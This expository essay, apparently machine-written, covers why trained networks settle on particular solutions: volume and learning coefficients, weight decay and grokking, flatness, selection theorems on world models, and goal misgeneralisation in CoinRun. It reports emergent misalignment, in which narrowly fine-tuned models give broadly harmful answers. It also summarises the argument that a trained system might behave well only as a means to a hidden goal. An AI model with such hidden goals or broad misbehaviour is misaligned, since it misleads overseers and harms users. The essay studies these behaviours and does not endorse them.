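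In the grokking experiment, networks went the opposite way, from memorising to generalising. Yet in both cases, they moved from the solution that occupied more parameter space to the one that occupied less. Volume may therefore help predict the order in which solutions appear, but the larger solution can be either the memorising or the generalising one.

Measurements of volume and of the learning coefficient sometimes disagree. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance for the Pythia model, the volume changed at the maximum rate, as if no direction were unusually flat. Measured learning coefficients are below that maximum. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the discrepancy comes from their stricter definition of the region or from how they weight distant parameter settings.

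Two solutions with different mechanisms can have the same coefficient. In the model trained on pairs of equal numbers, copying the first number and copying the second both have λ = ½. A difference in coefficients still shows that two solutions differ.

### From functions to mechanisms

Most of these results rank functions, or regions around individual networks. Ranking mechanisms requires a different sum. If M₁, M₂ and so on are all the mechanisms that compute f, then

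P(f) = P(M₁) + P(M₂) + …

and each term is itself a total over every setting of the weights that implements the mechanism. A common function can consist entirely of rare mechanisms. Suppose ten mechanisms compute f, each with a probability of 1%, and a single mechanism computes g with a probability of 5%. The function f is twice as probable as g, but g's mechanism is five times as probable as any of f's.

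Even for one function, implementations can differ in volume. Take networks P and Q from the discussion of loss barriers, which both compute tanh(x) in the form a₁tanh(b₁x) + a₂tanh(b₂x). In P, one unit does all the work and the other is idle (a₂ = 0, b₂ = 5). In Q, two identical units share the work. Their learning coefficients follow from how the loss responds to small changes:

- In P, changes to a₁, b₁ and a₂ each raise the loss quadratically, and b₂ has no effect. The coefficient is 3 × ½ = 1.5.
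- In Q, changing the total outgoing weight raises the loss quadratically, and so does moving b₁ and b₂ together. Shifting outgoing weight from one unit to the other has no effect. Moving b₁ and b₂ apart by equal amounts δ changes the output only in proportion to δ², and the loss in proportion to δ⁴. The coefficient is ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1.25.

After 10,000 examples, the difference of 0.25 favours the shared arrangement by a factor of 10,000^0.25 = 10, ignoring constant factors. This factor can't be calculated from P(f) alone, because P(f) adds the two arrangements together.

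Nobody knows how to carry out the full sum for a large network. Volume estimates based on straight lines from one trained network leave out equivalent networks elsewhere, including those behind a barrier. The sum also needs a rule for deciding which weight settings share a mechanism, and the modular addition case showed how much depends on that rule. A model in Mingard's thesis might be a starting point. It links each network in a family of small discrete networks to a logical formula built from "and", "or" and "not". One function can have several formulas. For example, "A or B" is equivalent to "A or (B and not A)". If the formula counts as the mechanism, researchers could in principle add up the weight settings for each formula.

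Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting weights that lead to a given final behaviour, which is closer to the outcome of training. The same measurement would work for mechanisms, and retraining with many seeds is a crude version of it. For example, 26 of 100 seeds produced two-stage sorters, which suggests that roughly 18% to 36% of the starting weights lead to that mechanism. The share rose to about 100% after a slight change in the starting distribution, although the set of weights that sort well stayed the same. The plain volume of that set therefore cannot explain the change, but its volume weighted by the starting distribution might. Counting seeds can also miss rare mechanisms, since one that never appears in 100 runs could still have a probability of about 3%.

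## Biases from training: weight size, order of learning and data

Training can be more likely to find one solution than another even when both occupy equal shares of parameter space, because it has its own biases. The best understood is a bias toward small weights.

### Efficient circuits

Cross-entropy keeps falling after a network gets every training example right, because higher logits make the correct answers more confident. Larger weights raise the logits, but weight decay pushes the other way by adding a penalty:

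total loss = cross-entropy + ½α‖θ‖²

Here α is the strength of the penalty and ‖θ‖ is the norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits from small weights. If two circuits both fit the data, weight decay favours the more efficient one. They use this to explain grokking. The network memorises first because that is quicker to learn, but the circuit for the general rule is more efficient, so training gradually strengthens it and weakens the memorising one.

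How completely one circuit replaces the other can depend on the depth of the network. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c^κ, so the penalty for logits of size w grows as w^(2/κ). Suppose memorising needs twice the norm of the general rule for the same logits, and the two circuits together must supply a fixed total:

- With κ = 1, the cheapest split is 80% from the general rule and 20% from memorising.
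- With κ = 2, the general rule should supply everything.
- With κ = 3, the general rule should again supply everything, but a network that only memorises is at a local minimum. The first small contribution from the other circuit adds more to the penalty than it saves.

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it should become less efficient as the dataset grows, while a circuit that computes the general rule should stay equally efficient. They confirmed both predictions by measuring networks that only memorised, because their labels were random, and networks that had learned the rule.

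There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the rule from all 12,769 sums and continued training them on a subset, which the networks already answered correctly. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell from near-perfect to near zero. This *ungrokking* happened at the same subset size whatever the strength of the weight decay, α. The theory predicts this because α affects both circuits equally.

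Near the critical size, the two circuits can coexist. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling test accuracy. This is weaker support for the theory, which allows such mixtures but does not require them. The theory is also incomplete, because grokking can occur without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias.

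### Why networks that add use waves

A penalty on weight size can also favour one way of computing a function over another. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) uses this to explain why networks trained on modular addition represent numbers as positions on circles. The *margin* is the smallest gap, across the training examples, between the score of the correct answer and the highest score of a wrong one. An earlier theorem shows that, for a broad class of networks, the best solutions approach the largest margin possible for their norm (the overall size of their weights) as the weight penalty approaches zero.

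Morwani and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer, in which each unit adds a weight for a to a weight for b, squares the sum and multiplies it by a weight for each answer c. Any such list of weights is a sum of waves of different frequencies. If û(j), v̂(j) and ŵ(j) are the strengths of frequency j in the unit's three lists, its average contribution to the margin is proportional to

Σ_j û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

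The norm limits the sum of the squared strengths, but the contribution multiplies three strengths together, so a unit contributes more when its weights are concentrated on fewer frequencies. Spreading the weights equally over n frequencies divides the unit's contribution by √n, so four frequencies give half as much as one.

The network as a whole needs many frequencies, because a single wave barely separates neighbouring answers. Modulo 71, the correct answer scores 1 on the slowest wave and its neighbours score 0.996. Adding up all 35 frequencies with equal strength gives the correct answer a score of 35 and every wrong answer a score of −0.5. Morwani and colleagues proved that in every maximum-margin network of this type with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units for modulus p, each unit uses a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one unit. Other solutions also fit all the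 sums, but their margins are smaller.

Networks trained modulo 71 matched the theorem closely when they used its unusual measure of weight size, the sum of the cubes of the units' norms. With ReLU units and the ordinary penalty, about 90% of the power in a typical unit's input weights was at one frequency. The margin explains why waves appear but not how many frequencies a network uses, since the theorem requires all of them and the transformers discussed earlier solved the task with only a few. The theorem also assumes training on every possible sum and does not cover attention.

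### What a network learns first

Training can also favour a solution because it appears early. Suppose the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained to output x₁, and one training pair in a thousand contains two independent numbers while the rest contain two equal ones. If both weights start at 0, gradient descent learns their correct sum about 2,000 times faster than their correct difference. The weights therefore stay near (0.5, 0.5) for a long time, where the model averages the two numbers, before they approach (1, 0), where it copies the first.

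An early feature can also block a later one permanently. Suppose x₁ = 3t and x₂ = t in every training example, and the target is t. The gradient for w₁ is three times as large as the gradient for w₂, so training from zero ends with weights (0.3, 0.1), and the first input supplies 90% of the answer. The error is then zero, so the second weight stops growing. Cross-entropy has a similar effect. The gradient on the correct answer's logit is proportional to 1 − p, so it is 500 times smaller once an easy feature has raised the probability p from 0.5 to 0.999.

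Some networks nevertheless replace what they learned first. Qin and colleagues recount that language models first rely on short word sequences and often switch to tree-like grammar later, a change known as structural grokking. Some pressure must still favour the later solution, such as weight decay or examples that the first solution gets wrong. The bracket classifiers that judged new strings by their first symbol may have lacked this pressure, as all were trained without weight decay. Earlier research cited by Li and colleagues suggests that weight decay removes leftover circuits.

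### Path dependence

*Path dependence* is how much the final solution depends on the course of training, and not only on the data, the loss and the architecture. If it is high, runs that differ only in their starting weights or data order end with different mechanisms, and a temporary change early in training has lasting effects. If it is low, runs reach the same solution despite different histories, as long as they train for long enough under the same conditions.

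Agreement between training runs that differ only in random seed is weak evidence of low path dependence, since the runs may all have started in similar ways. Comparing networks with deliberately different training histories is a better test. Ungrokking suggests low path dependence, because networks that had already learned the general rule still went back to memorising when the data favoured it. However, the shuffle-tracking networks were path-dependent, since training first on parity determined which algorithm they used later.

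The data also affect path dependence. In Qin and colleagues' question task, when the training data mixed the two types of copied statement, some stable runs learned one rule and some learned the other, even when only 10% of the statements favoured the linear rule.

Large models may also retain traces of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that different optimisers leave pretrained language models with different weights and activations, and that a model forgets less during fine-tuning if fine-tuning uses the same optimiser as pretraining. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) treats the loss of information about the starting weights as a property of the optimiser, so path dependence measured with one optimiser may not apply to another.

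### Equal pretraining loss, different language models

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) used language models to test whether the optimiser affects which of several equally good solutions a model learns. They generated artificial text from known rules so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Their models learned to fill in missing words and then had to identify grammatical categories.

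One study compared ordinary training with a version that deliberately made the model less useful for other tasks without raising its pretraining loss. It also tested a lookup table of the exact word probabilities, which has the lowest possible loss. The results table gives percent accuracy on two tasks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
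| Deliberately harmful training | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to *flatness*. They measure it with the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. A lower trace means a flatter minimum. On a third task, the ordinary model scored 55.7% and had a trace of 8.0, while the sabotaged model scored 50.2% and had a trace of 19.3.

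No model can predict missing words with certainty, so even at the lowest possible loss, each batch of text still changes the weights. Liu and colleagues prove that, with a very small learning rate, the noise in these updates makes plain stochastic gradient descent drift along the set of best solutions towards a lower trace.

In the model f(x) = abx with a target slope of 1, suppose the inputs have an average square of 1 and the loss is half the squared error. The trace of the loss's Hessian is then a² + b² at any perfect solution. This is 2 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, 0.25), so noise of this kind would favour balanced weights. Large learning rates exclude sharp solutions more directly. Gradient descent with learning rate η is unstable where the largest curvature exceeds 2/η. At perfect solutions of this model, the largest curvature equals the trace, so a learning rate of 0.2 rules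 out any with a trace above 10, including (4, 0.25).

The evidence linking flatness to useful features is weaker than the evidence linking noise to flatness. One of the models compared was trained in a way designed to harm it, and the experiments used the optimiser AdamW, which the theorem does not cover. But flatness also tracked accuracy across model sizes. As the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%, while pretraining loss stayed almost the same.

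Later work supports the broader claim that pretraining loss does not fully describe a model, but does not always support the role of flatness. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how close the best weights for different sources of text are to one another. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is near the best weights for every source and the other lies between best weights that are far apart. The paper's optimiser takes small steps on several sources in turn and then uses the total movement as its update, which favours directions that help them all. On a three-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K by up to 15% while leaving the pretraining loss nearly unchanged.

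For fine-tuning, the evidence on flatness is mixed. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), a study from the company Baseten, found that flatness did not reliably help predict performance on the fine-tuned task when the loss was equal. However, the optimiser Muon reached flatter minima than AdamW on all four datasets, and the models trained with Muon kept more of their general ability to follow instructions.

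In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), raising weight decay during pretraining from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the pretraining loss of a one-billion-parameter model from 2.609 to 2.706, but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue that developers should choose optimisers partly for the kind of solution they produce. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) found that, in financial forecasting, the optimiser determined which of several almost equally accurate functions a network learned.

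### How little data can tip the balance

A bias chooses freely only where the data leave a choice, and a few examples can remove it. In the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, let ε be the share of training pairs with independent numbers, and add a weight penalty of ½λ(w₁² + w₂²). At the minimum of the total loss,

w₁ − w₂ = ε/(ε + λ)

Fitting the data moves this difference towards 1, where the model copies the first number, while the penalty moves it towards 0, where the model averages the two numbers. The table shows the result for λ = 0.001.

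| Share of informative pairs | Weights | Output for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | (0.55, 0.45) | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | (0.75, 0.25) | 2.5 |
| 1% | (0.95, 0.05) | 2.9 |

Most of the change happens while fewer than 1% of examples are informative. The solution changes smoothly in this model, whereas ungrokking was abrupt. In both cases, the data determine how much a preference for small weights matters.

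### Narrow lessons and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts, such as "I am bored". Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning on other narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice, has the same effect. A model could fit the financial examples by giving bad advice only about money or by giving bad advice in general, and training often produces the general solution.

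One answer is that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed this by measuring efficiency and stability. This would fit the circuit efficiency account if the narrow solution needs extra machinery to restrict the bad advice to one subject.

In separate work, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model by training only nine very small additions to its weights. They found that different misaligned models converged to similar internal representations of misalignment, so the general solution may also use much the same mechanism each time.

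Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate to push training out of its current minimum. They looked for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but behaved clearly better elsewhere, and did not find one. This is consistent with a strong bias towards the general solution, though they acknowledge that the runs may never have left the same minimum.

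They also fine-tuned models on either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the low-rated answers caused more. Good chemistry answers contain no bad behaviour to generalise, so part of the effect may come from the model losing its earlier safety training.

The measurements are also in dispute. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples largely because the responses differed in length. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the cause of the broad generalisation is still contested, and cites evidence that misalignment scores depend substantially on which judge assigns them.

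### Five meanings of "simple"

Describing all these biases as favouring simple solutions is ambiguous, because "simple" can mean that a solution has a short program, small weights, low sensitivity to changes in its input or a flat region around it, or that a network learns it early. These meanings can conflict. For example, a short program can determine whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, but changing any entry changes the answer, so the output is as sensitive to the input as possible.

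Program length and sensitivity, as usually defined, are also properties of the function, so they cannot favour one of two mechanisms that compute the same function. Weight size and flatness can, but they may disagree. For example, the two arrangements compared earlier both compute tanh(x), the first with one working unit and one idle unit whose weights are set to zero, and the second with two identical units that each supply half the output. The squared weights add up to 2 in the first arrangement and 2.5 in the second, and the trace of the Hessian is also lower in the first, whatever the inputs. But the second has the lower learning coefficient and therefore more volume at strict tolerances.

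| Meaning of "simple" | Addition modulo 113, with ample data | Computing tanh(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Short program | General rule | Tie |
| Small weights | General rule | One unit |
| Flat region, by trace | Not compared | One unit |
| Flat region, by volume | Probably memorising | Two units |
| Learned early | Memorising | Depends on the starting weights |

The volume entry in the addition column relies on the earlier grokking experiment, where the region around the network shrank as the network generalised. With too little data, a bias towards small weights also favours memorising, although the program for the general rule is as short as before.

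Another problem with flatness is that rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function, as in the model abx. Two networks might therefore differ greatly in flatness while running the same algorithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an optimiser sensitive to such rescaling can favour one set of weights over another that computes the same function.

Researchers can use simplicity to predict what a network will learn only if they specify the measure of simplicity and the training procedure, and can compare the rival solutions before they know which one training will produce. Varma and colleagues did this when they predicted that shrinking the dataset would make a network forget the general rule. By contrast, the claim that the simplest rule wins does not predict which rule the bracket classifiers learn, because weight decay favours different rules at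 different depths. Researchers could make a similar prediction from an efficiency explanation of emergent misalignment if they measured the narrow and general solutions for a new dataset and predicted, before ordinary fine-tuning, whether the bad behaviour would spread.

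## What selection theorems fix about the inside of a trained network

The biases of training determine which of several equally good solutions a network reaches, whereas selection theorems identify what every solution must have to perform well. To conclude that a trained network has structure S, we need two premises: that training produces close to the best possible performance, and that every system that performs that well has S. If we grant the first, whether the argument succeeds depends on what S is.

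### The simplest good regulator

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that anything that controls a system well must model it. They concluded that the brain must model its environment. They measure success by the entropy of the outcome Z,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero when the outcome never varies.

Suppose the system is the weather outside, and the regulator can heat a room by 10 degrees with either a gas or an electric heater, cool it by 10 degrees, or do nothing. Entropy is zero here only if the temperature stays constant at 20°.

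| Outside | Simple regulator | Needlessly varied regulator | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | Gas heater | Gas or electric heater, by coin toss | 20° |
| 20° | Off | Off | 20° |
| 30° | Cooler | Cooler | 20° |

Both regulators are perfect, but only the simple one is a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, which requires a single response to each state of the system. Their proof has two steps:

1. In any one state, all the responses that an optimal regulator might choose lead to the same outcome. Otherwise it could lower the entropy by choosing the response with the more common outcome more often.
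2. These responses are interchangeable, so we can keep one for each state and drop the others.

The first step follows from the regulator's success and the second from its simplicity. The theorem is therefore about the "simplest optimal regulator", and Conant and Ashby acknowledge that a regulator that is equally successful but needlessly complex may not be a model.

Even the simplest regulators have little in common. One that always uses gas and one that always uses electricity both qualify, and the theorem does not cover how either arrives at its response. *General agents contain world models* adds that the response could be the same in every state. For example, if a room is so well insulated that it stays at 20° whatever the weather, a heating switch stuck at "off" would count as a model of the weather.

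### When memory is costly

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof also lets the regulator see the state of the system directly. A regulator that merely copies its input to its output can therefore count as a model. In his own version, the regulator has to estimate the state from incomplete data, and the conclusion concerns what it keeps in memory. He needs four conditions:

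- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in two rounds, and the regulator has to remember what it needs from the first.
- Memory is costly, so the regulator stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The second round determines which decision the regulator faces, and the possible decisions are varied enough that any difference in its estimate would matter for at least one of them.

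Under these conditions, the memory holds exactly the probability of each state given the first round of data.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, with both kinds equally likely, and the regulator sees two tosses. The probability that the coin favours heads is then 0.9 after two heads, 0.5 after one of each and 0.1 after two tails. Later, someone offers the regulator a ticket that pays $1 if the coin favours heads. It should buy at 70 cents only after two heads, and at 30 cents after either two heads or one of each. If either price may come up, it has to remember which of the three cases occurred, but not the order of the tosses.

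A regulator that also remembers the order makes equally good bets. Its memory holds an average of 1.95 bits instead of 1.58, and only a penalty for using more memory rules it out.

Wentworth's theorem therefore constrains the regulator's internals more than Conant and Ashby's does, but it requires a stronger assumption. Ordinary training does not directly penalise stored information. Weight decay penalises large weights rather than stored bits, though it can have a similar effect, as when it favours a hidden layer that keeps only the sum x₁ + x₂.

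The encoding also remains open, since the regulator can label the three cases in any way. Wentworth notes that optimal regulators with identical behaviour can differ internally.

### Working out the world from an agent's choices

More recent theorems need no assumption about simplicity. They concern *world models*, a term that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes as still ambiguous. Here it means the probabilities that govern the environment, sometimes together with its causal structure. An observer offers the agent choices for which the best answer depends on one of these probabilities, and infers that probability from what the agent chooses.

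*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) applies this idea to agents that cope with changes in their environment. Suppose an agent should take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. We tell it that someone will prevent the rain with probability q, and we raise q until the agent leaves the umbrella at home. If this happens at q = 0.5, half the original chance of rain must be 20%, so the original chance was 40%.

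Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent responds optimally to every change in a large class, an observer can work out from its choices the probabilities and causal relations of everything that affects its success. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as whether to take an umbrella. It holds for "almost all" environments, except finely balanced ones, such as those where a variable changes the spread of the payoff but not its average. In every other environment the theorem covers, the result applies to all agents that choose well enough, whatever their internal mechanism.

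In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues study agents that can pursue many goals and whose actions do change the environment. They treat an agent as a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each goal and history of events. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe the current one.

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability p. The agent's goal is *either* to press a blue button and then see the door open at most r times in 10 pulls, *or* to press a red button and then see it open more than r times. Its first move shows which alternative has the better chance. For p = 0.3, the best choices are:

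| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Blue |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Blue |

An observer who sees the agent switch between r = 2 and r = 3 can infer that p is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 pulls, the range would narrow to 0.296 to 0.306. Repeating this for every state, action and possible result gives the whole world model.

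Real agents are not optimal, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the estimate of p is then at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.02 for n = 1,001. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, the average error shrank at a similar rate, even though the agent still failed completely at some of those goals.

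What an observer can recover depends on what the agent is good at. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action, and its choices can still place no limit on p. It needs to know which action is best, but not by how much. An agent also needs to know less to be good at many goals than to cope with many changes. If two things always happen together, it can plan well without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once someone interferes with one of them.

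These results are stronger than the coherence theorems, which show only that an agent behaves *as if* it had certain beliefs and goals. Richens and colleagues note that one can assign beliefs and goals even to an agent that acts purely at random. By contrast, their method recovers the probabilities of the real environment.

### A planner and a table

The extraction method uses only the policy, so two networks with the same policy yield the same estimated world model. The theorem therefore applies to every mechanism that could produce that policy, but it cannot be used to tell those mechanisms apart.

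Suppose one agent stores p = 0.3 and calculates its chances, while another stores a table that lists "red" or "blue" for each value of r. Both contain a world model in the theorem's sense. If oiling the lever raises p to 0.6, changing that one number updates all the first agent's choices, but three entries in the second agent's table have to change (r = 3, 4 and 5). This difference matters to anyone hoping to correct an agent's beliefs by editing its world model.

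*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state. In the proof, an optimal agent makes one informed choice at the start and then acts completely at random. This works because random actions eventually lead it back to the lever and the goal has no deadline. For these goals, an agent could therefore consist of a table of first moves and a source of random numbers.

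Cifuentes points out that a penalty for delay might make the result false. The result also fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state. When all states look the same, the best policy for such goals does not depend on the probabilities, so nobody can recover them from the policy.

A table could not cover every goal in the theorem's premise, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their length. But the proof uses only a small subset of them. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so 50 goals for each would take 100,000 entries, which a modest network could store. A network too small to store all its choices must compute at least some of them, but that conclusion depends on the network's size as well as its performance.

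Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They add that the network's activations must also encode the model, since the activations determine the policy. This is true, and it limits what the weights can be. For example, if one copy of an agent makes the right choices for p = 0.3 and another makes the right choices for p = 0.6, the two cannot have the same weights. But the network only has to contain this information somewhere, in some form.

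### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts well has also learned a particular world model. They simulated planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions, which it did accurately even for solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet. A network whose representations were organised around Newton's mechanics should have learned this easily.

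The model's force predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula to describe them, they found a different nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of the data.

Good orbit prediction does not require a concept of force. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, so it was already clear that an accurate predictor could lack Newton's law. Yet an observer could calculate the forces from the network's own predictions. If x(t) is a planet's predicted position and the time step Δ is short, its acceleration is approximately

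[x(t + Δ) − 2x(t) + x(t − Δ)] / Δ²

and multiplying by the planet's mass gives the force. If the predictions are precise enough, Newton's law is therefore recoverable from the network's behaviour, even though the network did not draw on it when it had to learn about forces.

Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. They fine-tune a network many times on small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state of the world, and measure two things:

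- how often the network gives the same answer to two inputs that share a state;
- how often it gives different answers to two inputs with different states.

Both are necessary, because a network that always answers "yes" would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. In the board game Othello, the state is the position of the pieces, and many sequences of moves lead to the same position. Networks trained on such sequences tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, which is the distinction they need to predict the next move. But different positions can allow the same moves.

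The probe measures what a network learns from fine-tuning, which is only indirect evidence of what the network contains, because fine-tuning may fail to use information that is present. Richens and Everitt cite earlier research on Othello that found the position of the pieces in a network's activations and changed its predicted moves by altering those activations. A network could pass that test and still do badly on the probe. Probe results still matter in practice, since Vafa and colleagues found that networks with better results also did better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depend on the state.

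This is evidence against the loose inference that any network predicting a system well must have the scientist's model of it. It doesn't contradict the theorems about agents, because predicting orbits is different from achieving many different goals.

### Three kinds of conclusion

The results differ in how S relates to the set of equally good mechanisms.

| The conclusion holds for | Example | What it fixes |
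|---|---|---|
| Every mechanism that performs well enough | An observer can recover p from the agent's choices | Information in the policy |
| Mechanisms that also satisfy a further bias | Memory holds the probabilities and nothing else | The content of memory, up to relabelling |
| Some share of training runs | 26 of 100 sorters were two-stage | A frequency |

Conclusions that hold for every mechanism are the safest, but they tend to be less informative. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) go furthest in this direction in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They show that an observer can interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having a model. This covers even the simple artificial agents that seem to succeed without one, but it describes an interpretation rather than a part of the agent.

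Theorems that assume a further bias can reach much more specific conclusions. Morwani and colleagues' theorem, for instance, shows that each hidden unit of a network that adds numbers uses a single frequency if the network has the largest possible margin. Anyone who applies such a result to a trained network has to show that training imposed the bias. The same applies to the simplicity assumed in Conant and Ashby's theorem and the minimal memory assumed in Wentworth's.

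Arguments from volume, including the bound on how often random weights produce complex functions, show only what is probable. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that if training resembles Bayesian inference, it may for some time favor a simple but flawed solution over an accurate but complex one. Even the first premise of the inference is then a matter of probability.

### Is the shared level enough?

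A defender of selection theorems can reply that they are meant to describe what all successful systems share, not to distinguish a planner from a lookup table. For some purposes, that is the right level of description.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. To assess them reliably without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The same would apply to a medical AI system. A hospital that wants to know whether the system has this knowledge may not care how it is stored. Richens and colleagues also show that if nobody can learn how some part of the world works, no agent can be reliably good at long and varied tasks there, whatever its design.

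This reply works for questions about what information a system has or what it could achieve. It does not help someone who wants to find the world model in the weights or know what changing it would do. Wentworth hoped selection theorems would help with this kind of interpretability work too. The reply also requires choosing the level of description beforehand, because any two networks with the same outputs match at some level.

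### Repairing the inference

One way to get more out of the inference is to include complexity in the definition of good performance. The theorem would then describe the systems that minimise

error + c × complexity

where c is the price of complexity. In the coin example, remembering the order of the tosses takes 0.375 bits and never improves a bet, so any positive price removes it. But a high price also removes useful information. Suppose the 30-cent and 70-cent tickets are equally common. A regulator that remembers only whether it saw two heads loses about 3 cents per bet and saves 0.68 bits, so it comes out ahead if memory costs more than about 4.6 cents per bit. A useful theorem would therefore have to specify the price as well as the measure of complexity, and both would have to match what training does.

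Another repair is to prove what all solutions share inside, without assuming that training is biased toward particular ones. The best examples so far are the uniqueness results for tanh networks, because they show that equivalent networks share an internal structure, a core of units. But these results require a particular architecture and networks that compute exactly the same function, whereas extraction theorems tolerate errors and cover any design. Nobody has yet combined the two kinds of result for networks of practical size.

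A theorem could also predict how often S appears across random seeds. One good performer without S refutes the claim that all good performers have it, but not the claim that 95% of training runs produce it. Finding S in all of 59 independent runs would be evidence that the true share is at least 95%, because a lower share would produce that result less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). A prediction of this frequency would have to specify the distribution of the starting weights as well as the task, as the sorters showed.

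## Counting arguments about the goals of trained systems

Good performance in training can leave both a system's mechanism and its goal undetermined. Two agents may earn the same rewards throughout training but pursue different goals when their environment changes, and simple video games provide clear examples. Some AI safety researchers make the much stronger argument that, because so many goals would fit the training data, an advanced system may well behave as intended only as a means to some other end.

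### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

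When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains capable in new surroundings but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded.

The problem is hard to see from the score alone, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.5%.

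"Run to the right" was also just one description that fitted the agent's behavior, since the agent might have been heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, and the agent went through and kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, a second part of the agent that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

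To separate a wrong goal from mere failure, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) P(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) P(d)

The first number averages over possible goals R, and the second averages over fixed rules d that react to the surroundings without any goal. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward and the first number is larger than the second. In a test on artificial paths through a grid, the method gave paths to the goal's old position a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and gave paths that mostly wandered at random about 7%. Both this definition and the counting argument need P(R), a probability for each goal before anyone sees the agent act. The researchers concede that a useful choice of P(R) is generally hard to find.

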